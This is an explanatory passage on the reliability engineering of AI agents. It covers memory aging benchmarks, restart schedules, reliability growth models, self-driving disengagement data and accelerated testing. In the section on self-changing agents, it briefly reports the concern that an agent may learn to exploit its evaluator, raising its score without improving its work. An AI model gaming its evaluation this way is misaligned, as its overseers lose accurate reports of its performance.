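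Copies of an agent configuration start out identical, but each installation can go wrong in its own way. An administrator may connect the agent to the wrong mailbox or give it an expired key for the payment system. The agent may also misread a local instruction that seemed clear to its writer. Pan and colleagues list ambiguous prompts, overbroad permissions and changed tool schemas (the descriptions of what inputs a tool accepts) among the problems that can undermine a capable model. Across several hundred installations, such mistakes make some units more likely to fail than others, and the average failure rate falls as staff find and correct the mistakes.

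When staff correct a wrong permission for one customer, they bring that instance into line with the intended configuration, much as a factory replaces a faulty seal. If the intended configuration is wrong, every instance has the same fault, and burn-in cannot separate good instances from bad. Correcting that fault changes the design, so any improvement counts as reliability growth.

Ordinary requests can take a long time to expose installation mistakes. If one request in 200 needs a particular tool, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 requests will use it. Deliberately calling every tool once finds a dead connection within minutes. An overbroad permission is harder to find because it produces no error message. The agent works normally until it deletes a file it should not have been able to open, so someone has to compare its actual permissions with the intended ones.

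A staged release is the nearest equivalent of burn-in for a fault shared by every copy. The provider gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for failures, and then gradually extends it to the rest. This limits the number of people who encounter a bad version before the provider withdraws it but, unlike burn-in, does not weed out bad copies.

Suppose the online shop sends 500 requests to a new version of its refund agent. At the old rate of 0.3%, it would expect 1.5 serious failures, so it decides to withdraw the new version if there are five or more. If failures are independent, the rule has these effects:

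| Failure rate of the new version | Chance that the shop withdraws it |
|---|---|
| 0.3% (no change) | 2% |
| 0.6% (twice as high) | 18% |
| 2% (nearly seven times as high) | 97% |

The rule would catch a very large rise in the failure rate but would usually miss a doubling. With 5,000 requests and a limit of 24 failures, the shop would catch a doubling 89% of the time and would still have only a 2% chance of withdrawing a version as good as the old one. It makes sense to keep counting failures as the release widens, rather than assume the new version is sound because it passed the first stage.

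The requests in the first stage should also resemble later ones. If the shop starts with ordinary returns because they seem safe, it will learn little about how the agent handles gift cards. The shop handles 500 requests in a day and a half, which is too short to reveal problems that develop as an agent accumulates memory.

An update to a live service calls for the same precautions as the original release. Pan and colleagues want engineers to document each change and retest whatever it could affect. Even an apparently minor change can matter. If a supplier renames the refund amount field in its payment tool, an agent that had worked for months may start failing that day, even though its model and prompt haven't changed.

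### Software aging and planned restarts

A long-running program can age because it reserves memory and never releases it, leaves files locked, fragments its storage or accumulates rounding errors. Eventually it slows down, freezes or crashes. Researchers have observed this in telecommunications billing systems and safety-critical software.

The usual remedy is to restart the program before it fails. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) defines rejuvenation as shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. The paper proposes restarting servers when they are least busy, which increases their availability. A one-minute restart every night makes a service unavailable for 0.07% of the day, compared with a third of the day for a crash that nobody notices for eight hours.

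Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, described the benefit of restarting as preventing the crash or at least postponing it. But each restart makes the service briefly unavailable, so restarting can be done too often. Dohi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended Huang and colleagues' model to find the restart schedule with the lowest expected cost.

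An agent includes a good deal of conventional software, which can age like any other software. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary web services written by language models, rather than agents. They ran each program under load for 48 hours and looked for steady trends in memory use, response time and throughput. Memory use rose significantly in most combinations of program and environment, while the other two measures gave mixed results. The code had passed its functional tests, which did not reveal the problem.

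Programs written by people showed similar or stronger trends in a smaller comparison, so the growth in memory use is not unique to code from language models. Growth over 48 hours also does not show when, or whether, a program would crash. Operators can use the same established methods for the software around an agent, monitoring memory use and restarting the program at a quiet time if its memory use keeps rising.

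### How an agent's stored memory ages

A deployed instance keeps what it has stored about its users and its work when the program restarts. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents use such memories as those memories grow. Its six scenarios include a research assistant, a record of project decisions and a planner for software changes. They tested ten memory systems with six models in more than 400 runs, each lasting 50 to 200 sessions.

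In the main experiments, a simulated user mentions personal facts, such as a library membership number, during the first eight sessions. Later sessions add similar facts about other people, such as an uncle's or cousin's membership number. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions about the user, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of aging and measure each in a different way:

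| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What AgingBench measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The agent drops facts as it condenses its notes | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy from session 8 to session 50 on facts still in memory |
| Revision | A value changes and the agent gives an old one | Share of changed values answered with a version that is not current |
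| Maintenance | An intervention damages the memory | Extra share of stored facts lost after a change of model at session 30 |

The results depend heavily on the memory system. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, six of the ten systems had these losses:

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG: keeps the raw conversations and searches them | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
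| MemoryOS: a model writes separate entries, which the agent searches | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem: also searches entries written by a model | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Self-managed: the agent edits its own notes | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Summarize: a model rewrites a summary of limited length | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidating: a model also rewrites a limited memory | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

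Naive RAG never loses a fact, but as conversations accumulate, its search increasingly returns passages about the wrong person. Its accuracy on the user's own facts fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50. The consolidating system tracks changing values but loses almost everything the user mentioned only once.

One example from the experiments shows how a summary can lose a fact. In session 4, a user mentions being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. The summarising system records this 40% of the way through its summary. As the system adds new material, the line moves towards the end, reaching 93% of the way through by session 30. The summary then exceeds its length limit, the system cuts off the end, and the brand is gone by session 35.

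An agent that managed its own notes with the older GPT-4o mini lost the same fact more abruptly. From session 12 it named a neighbour's favourite brand instead of VelvetEssence, which was still in its notes but recorded as a store. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5. A smooth Weibull curve would describe this failure badly because it was sudden rather than gradual.

These failures are hard for a user to notice. With Naive RAG and GPT-4o mini, the agent rarely admitted that it did not know and increasingly gave another person's value. Zhu and colleagues also tested tasks that need a remembered fact but don't ask for it directly, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist". Accuracy was lower than on direct questions, and most of the wrong replies still looked complete. A company that waits for complaints may discover the problem late. Regularly asking each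 instance a few questions whose answers the company already knows can reveal it sooner.

### How far the aging results apply

Some combinations of model and memory method hardly aged over 50 sessions, although the study's title suggests that aging is general. Claude Haiku 5.5 with self-managed notes lost 1% of the facts from memory, its accuracy on the remaining facts fell by 3 percentage points, and it gave outdated versions of 4% of the changed values. When the researchers gave the model the entire history instead of a memory system, Haiku 5.5 answered 97% of the factual questions correctly at session 50, with almost no decline since session 8. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 8% in the same test.

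With the consolidating memory, Haiku 5.5 had 8% accuracy at session 50, about the same as GPT-4o mini's 7%, so a better model did not help every system. On questions about how many times a value had changed, accuracy fell to near zero as the changes accumulated, even with the full history in view. An agent that needs such totals should keep a running count.

A model's weights stay the same during a deployment, so they do not wear out. Zhu and colleagues traced an agent's memory failures by repairing one part of the memory process at a time. They first replaced the agent's search with one that always found the relevant entries in the stored memory. If the answers improved, the search had been at fault. They then supplied the relevant passages from the original conversations. If the answers improved further, the agent had failed to store the information properly. When given those passages,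 GPT-6 Luna almost never failed at either session 8 or session 50.

Unlike metal fatigue, much of this aging can therefore be reversed. If the fact is still in storage, a better search can recover it. If a summary has dropped it, the company can restore it from the original conversations, provided it kept them.

AgingBench measures accuracy on selected questions, not time to failure. To turn its results into a failure rate, an assessor needs to know how often real work depends on old facts. Suppose an agent fails 2% of requests for reasons unrelated to memory, and another 10% of requests depend on a fact from its first eight sessions. If its accuracy on those facts falls from 99% to 62%, as Naive RAG's did, and nothing else changes, its overall failure rate rises from about 2.1% to 5.8%. If only 0.1% of requests depend on such a fact, the rate stays close to 2%.

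The researchers generated the conversations and chose how many similar facts to plant, so memories in actual use may age faster or slower. Their results show that a wear-out period is possible for some agents and give a reason for it, but they don't establish the age at which it begins in actual use.

### Deciding whether to restart an old instance

For an instance that has worked for $t$ sessions without failing, the chance of a failure in the next $s$ sessions is

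$$1 - \frac{R(t+s)}{R(t)}$$

Suppose the time to failure follows a Weibull distribution with a scale of 100 sessions. The chance of failing in the next 20 sessions is then:

| Shape $k$ | New instance | Instance at session 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 30% |

If a restart makes the instance as good as new, the rule for replacing an agent during a run also applies to restarting it. At session 80, a restart cuts the risk from 30% to 4% when $k = 2$ and raises it from 10% to 36% when $k = 0.5$.

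Costs determine how often to restart. Let $c_r$ be the cost of a planned restart and $c_f$ the cost of a failure, including the restart that follows it. If the company restarts the instance after $\tau$ sessions or at a failure, whichever comes first, the long-run cost per session is

$$C(\tau) = \frac{c_r R(\tau) + c_f\,(1 - R(\tau))}{\int_0^\tau R(t)\,dt}$$

The top of the fraction is the average cost of one period between restarts, and the bottom is the average length of that period. If a planned restart costs 1 unit and a failure costs 10, the cost per 100 sessions is:

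| Shape $k$ | Restart every 10 sessions | Restart every 34 sessions | Restart only after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 21 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

With $k = 2$, the best interval between planned restarts is 34 sessions, which nearly halves the cost. Restarting every 10 sessions costs about as much as never planning a restart. If the hazard is constant or falling, every planned restart wastes money.

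The calculation also depends on how much useful state a restart destroys. An agent that has learned a customer's habits, unfinished jobs and exceptions to the usual rules may need hours of help to relearn them. If the loss from a planned restart is 5 units instead of 1, the best interval for $k = 2$ grows to about 110 sessions, and the saving shrinks to 3%.

The average failure rate falls when the company shuts down badly installed instances, so a falling average does not by itself show that restarts are harmful. Restarting one of the remaining instances with its permissions and connections intact would not bring back the early failures, but reinstalling it from scratch might, because someone could make a new mistake. To tell these cases apart, the company has to follow the same installations over time and compare instances running the same version.

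The different kinds of restart also fix different problems. Restarting only the program clears leaked memory and locked files but keeps the agent's notes, so it fixes software aging but not interference or outdated facts. Clearing the notes removes the confusing entries, but also everything the agent needs to know. After a complete wipe, an agent in AgingBench would know none of the user's facts, which is worse than any of the compression losses in the table.

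Restoring an earlier copy of the notes, such as the summary from session 30, would bring back VelvetEssence but also values that have since changed. In one simulated history, the user names 40 successive coworking spaces in 200 sessions, so a copy 20 sessions old would be about four moves out of date. Rebuilding the notes from the original conversations avoids this problem if the agent processes the later changes correctly, but the agent may lose the same facts again if it rewrites the notes within the same length limit.

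Restarting the agent does not help when the cause lies outside it. If the shop changes its refund policy and nobody updates the page the agent reads, failures will increase with the age of the deployment, as they do in wear-out. A restarted agent will read the same outdated page and make the same mistakes.

### Changing the model behind an old memory

Replacing the model can start a new period of early failures. In AgingBench, the replacement model took over writing the memory at session 30, while the original model kept answering the questions. This separated the damage to the stored facts from any difference in how well the two models answer.

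Changing the model had almost no effect on systems that only searched a store of conversations or entries. Memories that a model kept rewriting changed considerably, and a newer model was not always better for them. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in a system with a consolidating memory, the share of the original facts lost by session 50 was 64 percentage points higher than without the change. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o mini in a system with self-managed notes, the loss was 21 points lower. The effects varied widely between simulated histories, with a standard deviation of 30 points for the self-managed notes, so a company can't predict the effect on a particular instance from the average.

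A staged release that includes only new customers would miss this kind of damage, because their agents have no old memories to lose. The first stage should include some long-running instances. Before the release, the provider can copy their memories, continue one copy with the old model and one with the new, and ask both the same questions after several more sessions. The log should then record how many sessions each instance has run since deployment and since its last model change. If failures rise after a change, the assessor can compare instances with the same number of sessions since deployment that did and did not receive the new model, and keep the original memories so that the company can reverse the change.

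## Fitting reliability growth models as faults are fixed

When engineers fix the cause of a failure, the next version of an agent should fail less often. A reliability growth model describes this decline as a curve, which engineers fit to the failures recorded so far. They can use the curve to estimate the current failure rate and predict how much more testing it will take to reach a target rate. An average over the whole history would misrepresent the current rate because it includes failures from earlier versions with more faults.

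Most growth models are non-homogeneous Poisson processes. Failures occur independently, as in the earlier Poisson calculation of an interval for the MTBF, but their rate can change with exposure. Let $m(t)$ be the expected number of failures up to exposure $t$, which is the usual notation for growth models (earlier, $m(t)$ stood for the failure intensity itself). The failure intensity is then the slope $m'(t)$, and the number of failures between $t_1$ and $t_2$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean

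$$\Delta = m(t_2) - m(t_1)$$

The chance of no failure in that stretch is $e^{-\Delta}$, and the current MTBF is $1/m'(t)$. The models differ in the shape of $m(t)$.

### Models with a fixed number of faults

The Jelinski-Moranda model starts with $K$ faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate $\phi$. After every failure, engineers remove the fault responsible. Before failure number $i$, the failure rate is therefore

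$$z_i = \phi\,(K - i + 1)$$

If a program has 20 faults and each causes failures at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the program fails about every 5 hours at first. After ten repairs it fails about every 10 hours, and the last fault takes 100 hours on average to appear.

Yim (2025) lists the model's assumptions in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*: failures are independent and equally severe, tests resemble actual use, and engineers repair each fault at once without adding another.

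The Goel-Okumoto model turns the same idea into a smooth curve:

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}), \qquad m'(t) = ab\,e^{-bt}$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of faults at the start and $b$ is the rate at which each one causes a failure. Suppose $a = 100$ and $b = 0.02$ per hour. At the start, the program fails twice an hour. After 100 hours of testing and repair, engineers have found about 86 faults and 14 remain. Each remaining fault adds 0.02 failures per hour, so the failure intensity is 0.27 per hour and the current MTBF is 3.7 hours. Dividing the 100 hours by the 86 failures would give only 1.2 hours.

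To reach an MTBF of 100 hours, the team would need about 265 hours of testing in total. By then, the expected number of remaining faults would be one half.

### Models without a fixed total

The Musa-Okumoto model allows for some faults causing failures much more often than others. Testers meet the frequent ones first, so early repairs help more than later ones. Every failure and repair lowers the intensity by the same percentage, and the expected number of failures has no upper limit:

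$$m(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + \lambda_0\theta t), \qquad m'(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1 + \lambda_0\theta t}$$

The starting intensity is $\lambda_0$, and $\theta$ sets the size of the improvement from each repair. If $\lambda_0$ is 2 per hour and $\theta$ is 0.0173, the model predicts the same 86 failures in the first 100 hours as the Goel-Okumoto example, but a very different future:

| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
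|---|---|---|
| Expected failures by hour 50 | 63 | 58 |
| Expected failures by hour 100 | 86 | 86 |
| MTBF at hour 100 | 3.7 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Testing needed for an MTBF of 100 hours | 265 hours | About 5,800 hours |
| Expected failures by then | About 100 | About 307 |

A team with 100 hours of data could easily fail to tell these curves apart. Yet if testing runs day and night, one curve predicts that the team will reach the target in a week, and the other predicts nearly eight months.

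The power law is also open-ended. In the 1960s J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that failures per hour often fell along a straight line when he plotted them against total test hours on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned this pattern into a non-homogeneous Poisson process, now known as the Crow-AMSAA model:

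$$m(t) = \lambda t^\beta, \qquad m'(t) = \lambda\beta t^{\beta - 1}$$

The system is improving if $\beta$ is below 1, steady if it equals 1, and deteriorating if it is above 1. The same thresholds apply to the Weibull shape $k$, but $\beta$ describes repeated failures of one system under repair rather than the first failures of many units.

Engineers can estimate the parameters with a calculator. For $n$ failures at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$ in a test of length $T$,

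$$\hat\beta = \frac{n}{\sum \ln(T/t_i)}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{n}{T^{\hat\beta}}, \qquad \text{current MTBF} = \frac{T}{n\hat\beta}$$

Suppose an agent fails at 10, 30, 80, 200 and 450 hours in a 500-hour test, and engineers correct the cause each time. The natural logarithms of 500 divided by each failure time add up to 9.58, so the estimated shape parameter $\hat\beta$ is 5/9.58, or about 0.52. The estimated MTBF at the end of the test is about 192 hours, compared with an average of 100 hours over the whole test.

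Five failures are weak evidence, however. The 95% interval for $\beta$ runs from 0.17 to 1.07, so a constant failure rate could have produced the same times.

Long extrapolations are especially sensitive to $\beta$. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) illustrates this for self-driving cars, using invented starting figures and a target of one death per 100 million miles. In the notation above, reaching that target would take 4 trillion test miles if $\beta$ is 0.5 and about $10^{21}$ if $\beta$ is 0.7.

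### Growth models on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the best public record of an AI system's failures over time. California requires companies to report every disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode that either the car or its safety driver can start, along with the miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They assumed that each company's disengagements per mile changed by a constant percentage every month. Their estimates, with intervals calculated from their standard errors, were:

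| Company | Disengagements | Thousands of miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved, while Waymo and Zoox showed no clear change. Cruise's estimate amounts to a fall of about 80% over two years.

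Waymo's result depends on how much the monthly counts are assumed to vary by chance. In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean, but the variance was twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. This can happen when failures cluster, for instance because a company tests on harder routes for a month. Pan and colleagues widened the standard errors to account for the extra variance. Without this correction, Waymo's slope would have been almost twice its standard error and looked like weak evidence of growth.

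In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues had analysed the same 479 disengagements in more detail. They fitted three growth curves and a flexible curve to the records of individual cars, using each car's daily mileage as its exposure. Like Pan and colleagues, they found improvement at Cruise and Pony AI and a constant rate at Zoox. But they also concluded that Waymo had improved, from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles.

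The two studies allow for different kinds of variation. Hong and colleagues checked whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others and found almost no sign of it. Their growth curves do not allow for months in which failures cluster. The later study does allow for them, and this weakened the evidence for Waymo's downward trend. Waymo may well have improved, but a company in its position could not yet rely on that trend.

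In the earlier study, Pony AI's rate fell from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.1, but all the disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. None of the three growth curves fitted Pony AI's record well. For Waymo, all three fitted almost equally well, so there was no clear basis in the data for choosing between them.

Engineers can also choose a model by how well it predicts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, the researchers used each model to predict the distance to the next one and compared it with the actual distance. Predictions from Goel-Okumoto were too optimistic, and those from some other models were too pessimistic. The probabilities from Musa-Okumoto came closest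 to the observed frequencies.

The researchers then adjusted each model for its past errors, after which most of the models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommend repeating this comparison for every product, because choosing a model by how plausible its assumptions sound has worked badly, and the model that has predicted best so far may not continue to do so.

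*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, because safety drivers may take over when there is no danger or fail to take over when there is. An agent's log has the same weakness if it counts staff interventions as failures.

### Retraining a classifier and running a changing service

Developers often repair AI systems by training them further. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues fitted growth models to an image classifier as they retrained it. The researchers trained it on 50,000 small pictures until it was about 70% accurate. They then used two standard methods to distort other pictures so that the classifier would mislabel them, counted its errors on a mixture of clean and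 distorted pictures, and retrained it on that mixture. They repeated the cycle about 30 times.

Pan and colleagues' growth model predicted the cumulative number of errors from the conditions in each round, including the amount of distortion, the mix of attacks and the learning rate. They fitted it to the first 90% of the data and predicted the rest. They report that including these conditions helped the model follow the error counts. But the last 10% of about 30 rounds is only about three rounds, which is a short test for a model with several adjustable parameters.

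Accuracy fell at first under attack, then recovered and improved with retraining. A growth curve that allows only improvement cannot fit the initial fall, so the researchers also modelled accuracy separately, as the previous round's value plus a change that could be positive or negative.

"Removing a fault" also means something different here, because retraining to fix one error can change every weight in the network and so affect other errors. The fitted curve can summarise how the errors declined, but its estimate of how many the classifier would eventually make is not a count of defects that someone could find and list.

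Yim studied a larger case, seven years of outages in machine-learning services that reach billions of devices. Outages fell substantially after the first 40 months, though the rate rose in some periods. Developers kept adding features and releasing new code, sometimes daily, so they introduced new faults while removing old ones. Yim argues that a model that assumes a fixed initial number of faults cannot describe such a service.

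The causes of the outages support this argument. In the last three years, experiments accounted for 18.6% of outages and migrations for 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for machine learning. The statistical evidence is less direct, because Yim fitted general probability distributions to the outages rather than testing the Jelinski-Moranda or Goel-Okumoto models on them.

Yim forecast the monthly number of outages directly instead of fitting a growth model. Over six years, a large pre-trained forecasting model had the smallest errors, but they were on average only 1.3% smaller than those from using the mean of the previous six months. In the last two years, when outages varied less, a simple moving average did better. A company with a mature agent service and regular small changes might likewise get most of what it needs from a recent average.

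### The assumptions applied to agents

No published study appears to have fitted a growth model to the failures of a language-model agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives the Goel-Okumoto curve from its Markov chain as a limit for rare failures, but does not fit it to repair data. Pan and colleagues expect growth models to work for agents once companies keep suitable logs. Without such fits, the case for or against these models rests on how well their assumptions match what agents do.

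*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) rejects the premise altogether, arguing that software reliability methods need interpretable chains of cause and effect, which agents do not have. That claim is too sweeping, because some agent failures are easy to trace, such as refunds that start failing after a supplier renames a field in a payment tool. A growth curve also needs only dates, exposure and failure counts, and it can fit well even if nobody understands why a repair worked. The paper also describes deployments in which the monitored figures stay normal while the quality of the output declines. This warning is harder to dismiss, because a team could fit a convincing growth curve when its oracle has only stopped catching failures.

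#### A finite stock of faults

A conventional program has a limited amount of code, so it is somewhat reasonable to assume it contains a fixed number of mistakes. An agent accepts almost any text, and its failures can rarely be traced to a particular line of code. The online shop's refund agent might misread messages that mention two orders, but only when the customer is sarcastic about one of them. Engineers could count this as one fault or twenty, and customers will keep sending messages that combine such features in new ways.

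This makes the Goel-Okumoto estimate of "14 faults left" close to meaningless for an agent. The Musa-Okumoto model and the power law are safer starting points because neither assumes a finite number of faults. Both still assume that reliability improves smoothly, which is doubtful for reasons covered under the next assumption.

#### Repairs that add no new faults

Editing an agent's prompt changes the instructions for every run, including those that were going well. Suppose a refund goes to the wrong order, and the shop adds "always confirm the order number before paying" to the prompt. The agent may now ask customers for a number they have already given, and some of them will give up.

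*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how often a change that helps in some cases can do harm in others. The researchers gave six models 17 programming tasks, first in a single attempt and then with agent programs that let the model run and revise its code. Across the 102 combinations of model and task, one agent program raised the number of successful runs on 31 and produced the first successes on another 10. It lowered the number on 11 and removed every success on one. With a second agent program, 31 combinations improved and 18 got worse.

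Some of these changes must be due to luck, since each result rests on five runs. If the true success rate stays at 60%, a second set of five runs will have fewer successes than the first about 37% of the time. Luck also inflates the number of improvements.

A growth model can account for repairs that introduce new faults. Suppose that in the Goel-Okumoto example every ten repairs introduce three new faults on average. The number of remaining faults then falls at 70% of the original rate. After 100 hours, 25 faults remain instead of 14, and the MTBF is 2.0 hours instead of 3.7. If each repair introduced one new fault on average, the MTBF would not improve however many faults the team fixed.

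Narrower repairs should do less damage. *FIRE* (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line and often fail after solving the hard part of a task, for example while delivering the result. The researchers turned observed failures into short instructions that appear only when a run reaches a state that preceded such failures. On the 14 tasks where the instructions could apply, a mid-priced model with the instructions performed about as well as a stronger model without them, at about half the cost.

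#### An unchanged operational profile

The same refund agent has a serious failure rate of 0.3% with October's mix of requests and 0.77% with January's. A growth model fitted across the winter would show deterioration after Christmas. If the mix returned to normal in spring, the model would show reliability growth even though engineers had not improved the agent.

Testing has the same problem when testers choose the cases. They may spend a week on gift cards, find most of the failures there, and move on to ordinary returns, where failures were always rare. The failure count then falls as much because of the move as because of the repairs. The shop can avoid this by fitting a separate curve to each kind of request, or by weighting each failure by how common that kind of request is in actual use.

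The shop should also plot its curve against runs rather than calendar days, or the busy November sale would look like a setback.

#### Failures that stop after a repair

The simplest models assume that each fault causes one recorded failure and then disappears. But one fault can cause many failures before anyone corrects it, as the outdated policy page did with the 12 refund failures. On a growth curve of discovered faults, those 12 count as one discovery. Yim describes a variant, the delayed S-shaped model, that allows time between seeing a failure and isolating its cause, so its intensity rises before it falls.

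It is also hard to know whether a repair to an agent has worked. *FIRE* found that 16 to 19 of 87 command-line tasks, depending on the model, passed in exactly one of two identical attempts. An engineer who changed the prompt between attempts could easily have credited the edit with some of those successes.

The number of clean reruns needed to judge whether a repair worked depends on how often the request failed before. If it failed half the time, the chance of five clean reruns after a useless repair is only 3%. If it failed one time in ten, it takes 29 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

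### Failures that no repair removes

AI programs can fail without containing a bug. Bastani and Chen argued in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* (1990) that conventional reliability models need changes to account for "intrinsic faults", such as the limits of the rules of thumb that a program uses to search for an answer. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (1995), Chen, Bastani and Tsao studied planners that had to find and carry out a response before a deadline. These planners could fail even after engineers had removed every software bug, because their method was not good enough for the problem.

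The counterpart for a language-model agent is a low rate of errors that appear on no particular kind of request and survive every edit to the prompt. A constant $c$ can represent them in a growth model:

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}) + ct, \qquad m'(t) = ab\,e^{-bt} + c$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.05 failures per hour in the earlier example. After 100 hours of testing, the MTBF is 3.1 hours instead of 3.7. After 265 hours, it is 17 hours instead of 100. Further repairs cannot raise it above 20 hours.

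A team would struggle to detect this limit early, because in the first 100 hours the constant adds only 5 failures to the expected 86, far too few to distinguish from chance. Rerunning every failed request 20 times can give an earlier warning. If many of them fail only once or twice, with no common cause, the team is probably near the limit. If the same requests fail every time, there is still something to repair.

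The floor applies to a particular configuration, not to agents in general. A better model may lower it, and so may a separate check that compares each refund with the order before payment. Both change the system more than adding a line to the prompt does, so the team should not expect the old curve to predict their effect.

### Replacing the model

Most growth models assume that each version is the previous one with a fault removed. That assumption doesn't hold when an agent switches to a new language model, which may solve old problems but fail on requests that the previous one handled well.

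Ignoring the break can overstate the current MTBF. In the power-law example, the fitted MTBF at hour 500 was 192 hours. Suppose the provider replaces the model at that point, and the agent then fails at 550, 600, 650 and 700 hours. Fitting the power law to all nine failures gives a $\beta$ of 0.77, which still indicates growth, and a current MTBF of 101 hours, about twice the new configuration's average of 50 hours between failures. Starting a new series at hour 500 gives the correct average, though four failures leave a 95% interval of about 20 to 180 hours.

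*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* explains why a growth model's good past predictions offer little protection. The prediction that matters is for the system after its latest change, which may have raised the failure rate sharply, and the data cannot reveal this until the next failure. The researchers therefore consider growth models useful for planning when failures are plentiful, but unsuitable for showing that a safety-critical system meets a requirement that failures be very rare.

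### Agents that change themselves

Some agents rewrite their own notes, instructions or code, so there can be almost as many versions as runs, and many of the changes are not responses to failures. *The reliability of embedded AI systems* (Bastani and Chen, 1993) includes the changing database behind an AI program in its reliability model, but programs at that time did not revise their own working methods as a language-model agent can. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo and Pan, 2026) lists the reliability of self-evolving agents as an open problem.

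Pan and colleagues describe two ways apparent growth can mislead. An update may improve one task but damage an older ability that nobody is measuring. An agent may also learn to exploit the evaluator, raising its score without doing the work any better. They want fresh testing of each change the agent keeps, a comparison of failures before and after the change, and human confirmation of changes with serious consequences.

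If an agent edits its notes after every run, testing each edit would take more resources than the work itself. The operator could instead save a copy of the agent every week and run all the copies on the same requests. A trend across the copies shows whether the edits are helping. It gives little basis for predicting next month's reliability, because future edits will depend on what the agent happens to experience.

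### Adjusting the models for agents

Pan and colleagues suggest including the version of the model, tools, documents and memory rules as covariates, which are variables that can raise or lower the failure intensity. Zheng and colleagues give the usual form, which in the notation used here is

$$m'(t) = m_0'(t)\,e^{c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \cdots}$$

The baseline $m_0'(t)$ describes the general trend. If $x_1$ is 0 before a prompt edit and 1 after it, the edit multiplies the failure intensity by $e^{c_1}$. For example, a $c_1$ of −0.5 reduces the intensity by 39%.

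Estimating such effects takes many failures. Suppose the shop edits its refund prompt at the end of October, and serious failures drop from 30 to 18 per 10,000 runs with the same mix of requests. That is a 40% fall, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of two thirds to a rise of 8%. The shop also corrected the outdated policy page, which had caused 12 of October's 30 failures. That correction alone would account for the drop, so the prompt edit may have had no effect. Covariates can't separate the effects of two changes made at the same time.

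A change point is a date at which the intensity may jump to a new level. It describes the replacement of a model better than a smooth curve, and the date is known if the release was announced. If the provider makes an unannounced change, an assessor can try every possible date and keep the one that best divides the record into two periods with different rates. Some date will look like a jump even when the failure rate is constant, so this search needs stronger evidence than a test of one date chosen in advance. The assessor can find out how much stronger by running the same search on simulated data with a constant rate.

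The third adjustment is a fixed regression suite, a set of requests that engineers run on every version. It should contain requests that failed in the past, to check that repairs still hold, and ordinary requests that used to succeed, to catch new faults. Because the requests stay the same, changes in customers' behaviour cannot affect the comparison between versions.

The suite should run several times on both the old version and the new one. In *FIRE*, two identical attempts gave different results on 18% to 22% of tasks. So if a new version changes the result on one request in five, two runs of the old version might have differed just as much.

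Engineers who keep adjusting the prompt until the tests pass will eventually tune the agent to the requests in the suite. Hiding some of those requests from the engineers gives a fairer check. The suite can then help them decide whether a repair is safe to release, but like other debug testing, it does not estimate the failure rate in use, so the growth curve needs separate data.

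## Making agents fail sooner in accelerated tests

Engineers have few failures to study when a system is reliable. In October, the online shop's refund agent had a class 4 failure, such as a payment to the wrong person, about once in 5,000 runs. The shop would need about 50,000 realistic tests to see ten of these before a launch. Hardware makers also run short of time. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose parts must work for 10 or 15 years, although the builders may have only eight months to test them.

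In accelerated testing, engineers run a product harder or under harsher conditions than normal so that it fails sooner, then calculate how long it would last in ordinary use. The calculation is the difficult step, especially for agents.

### Converting test hours into hours of normal use

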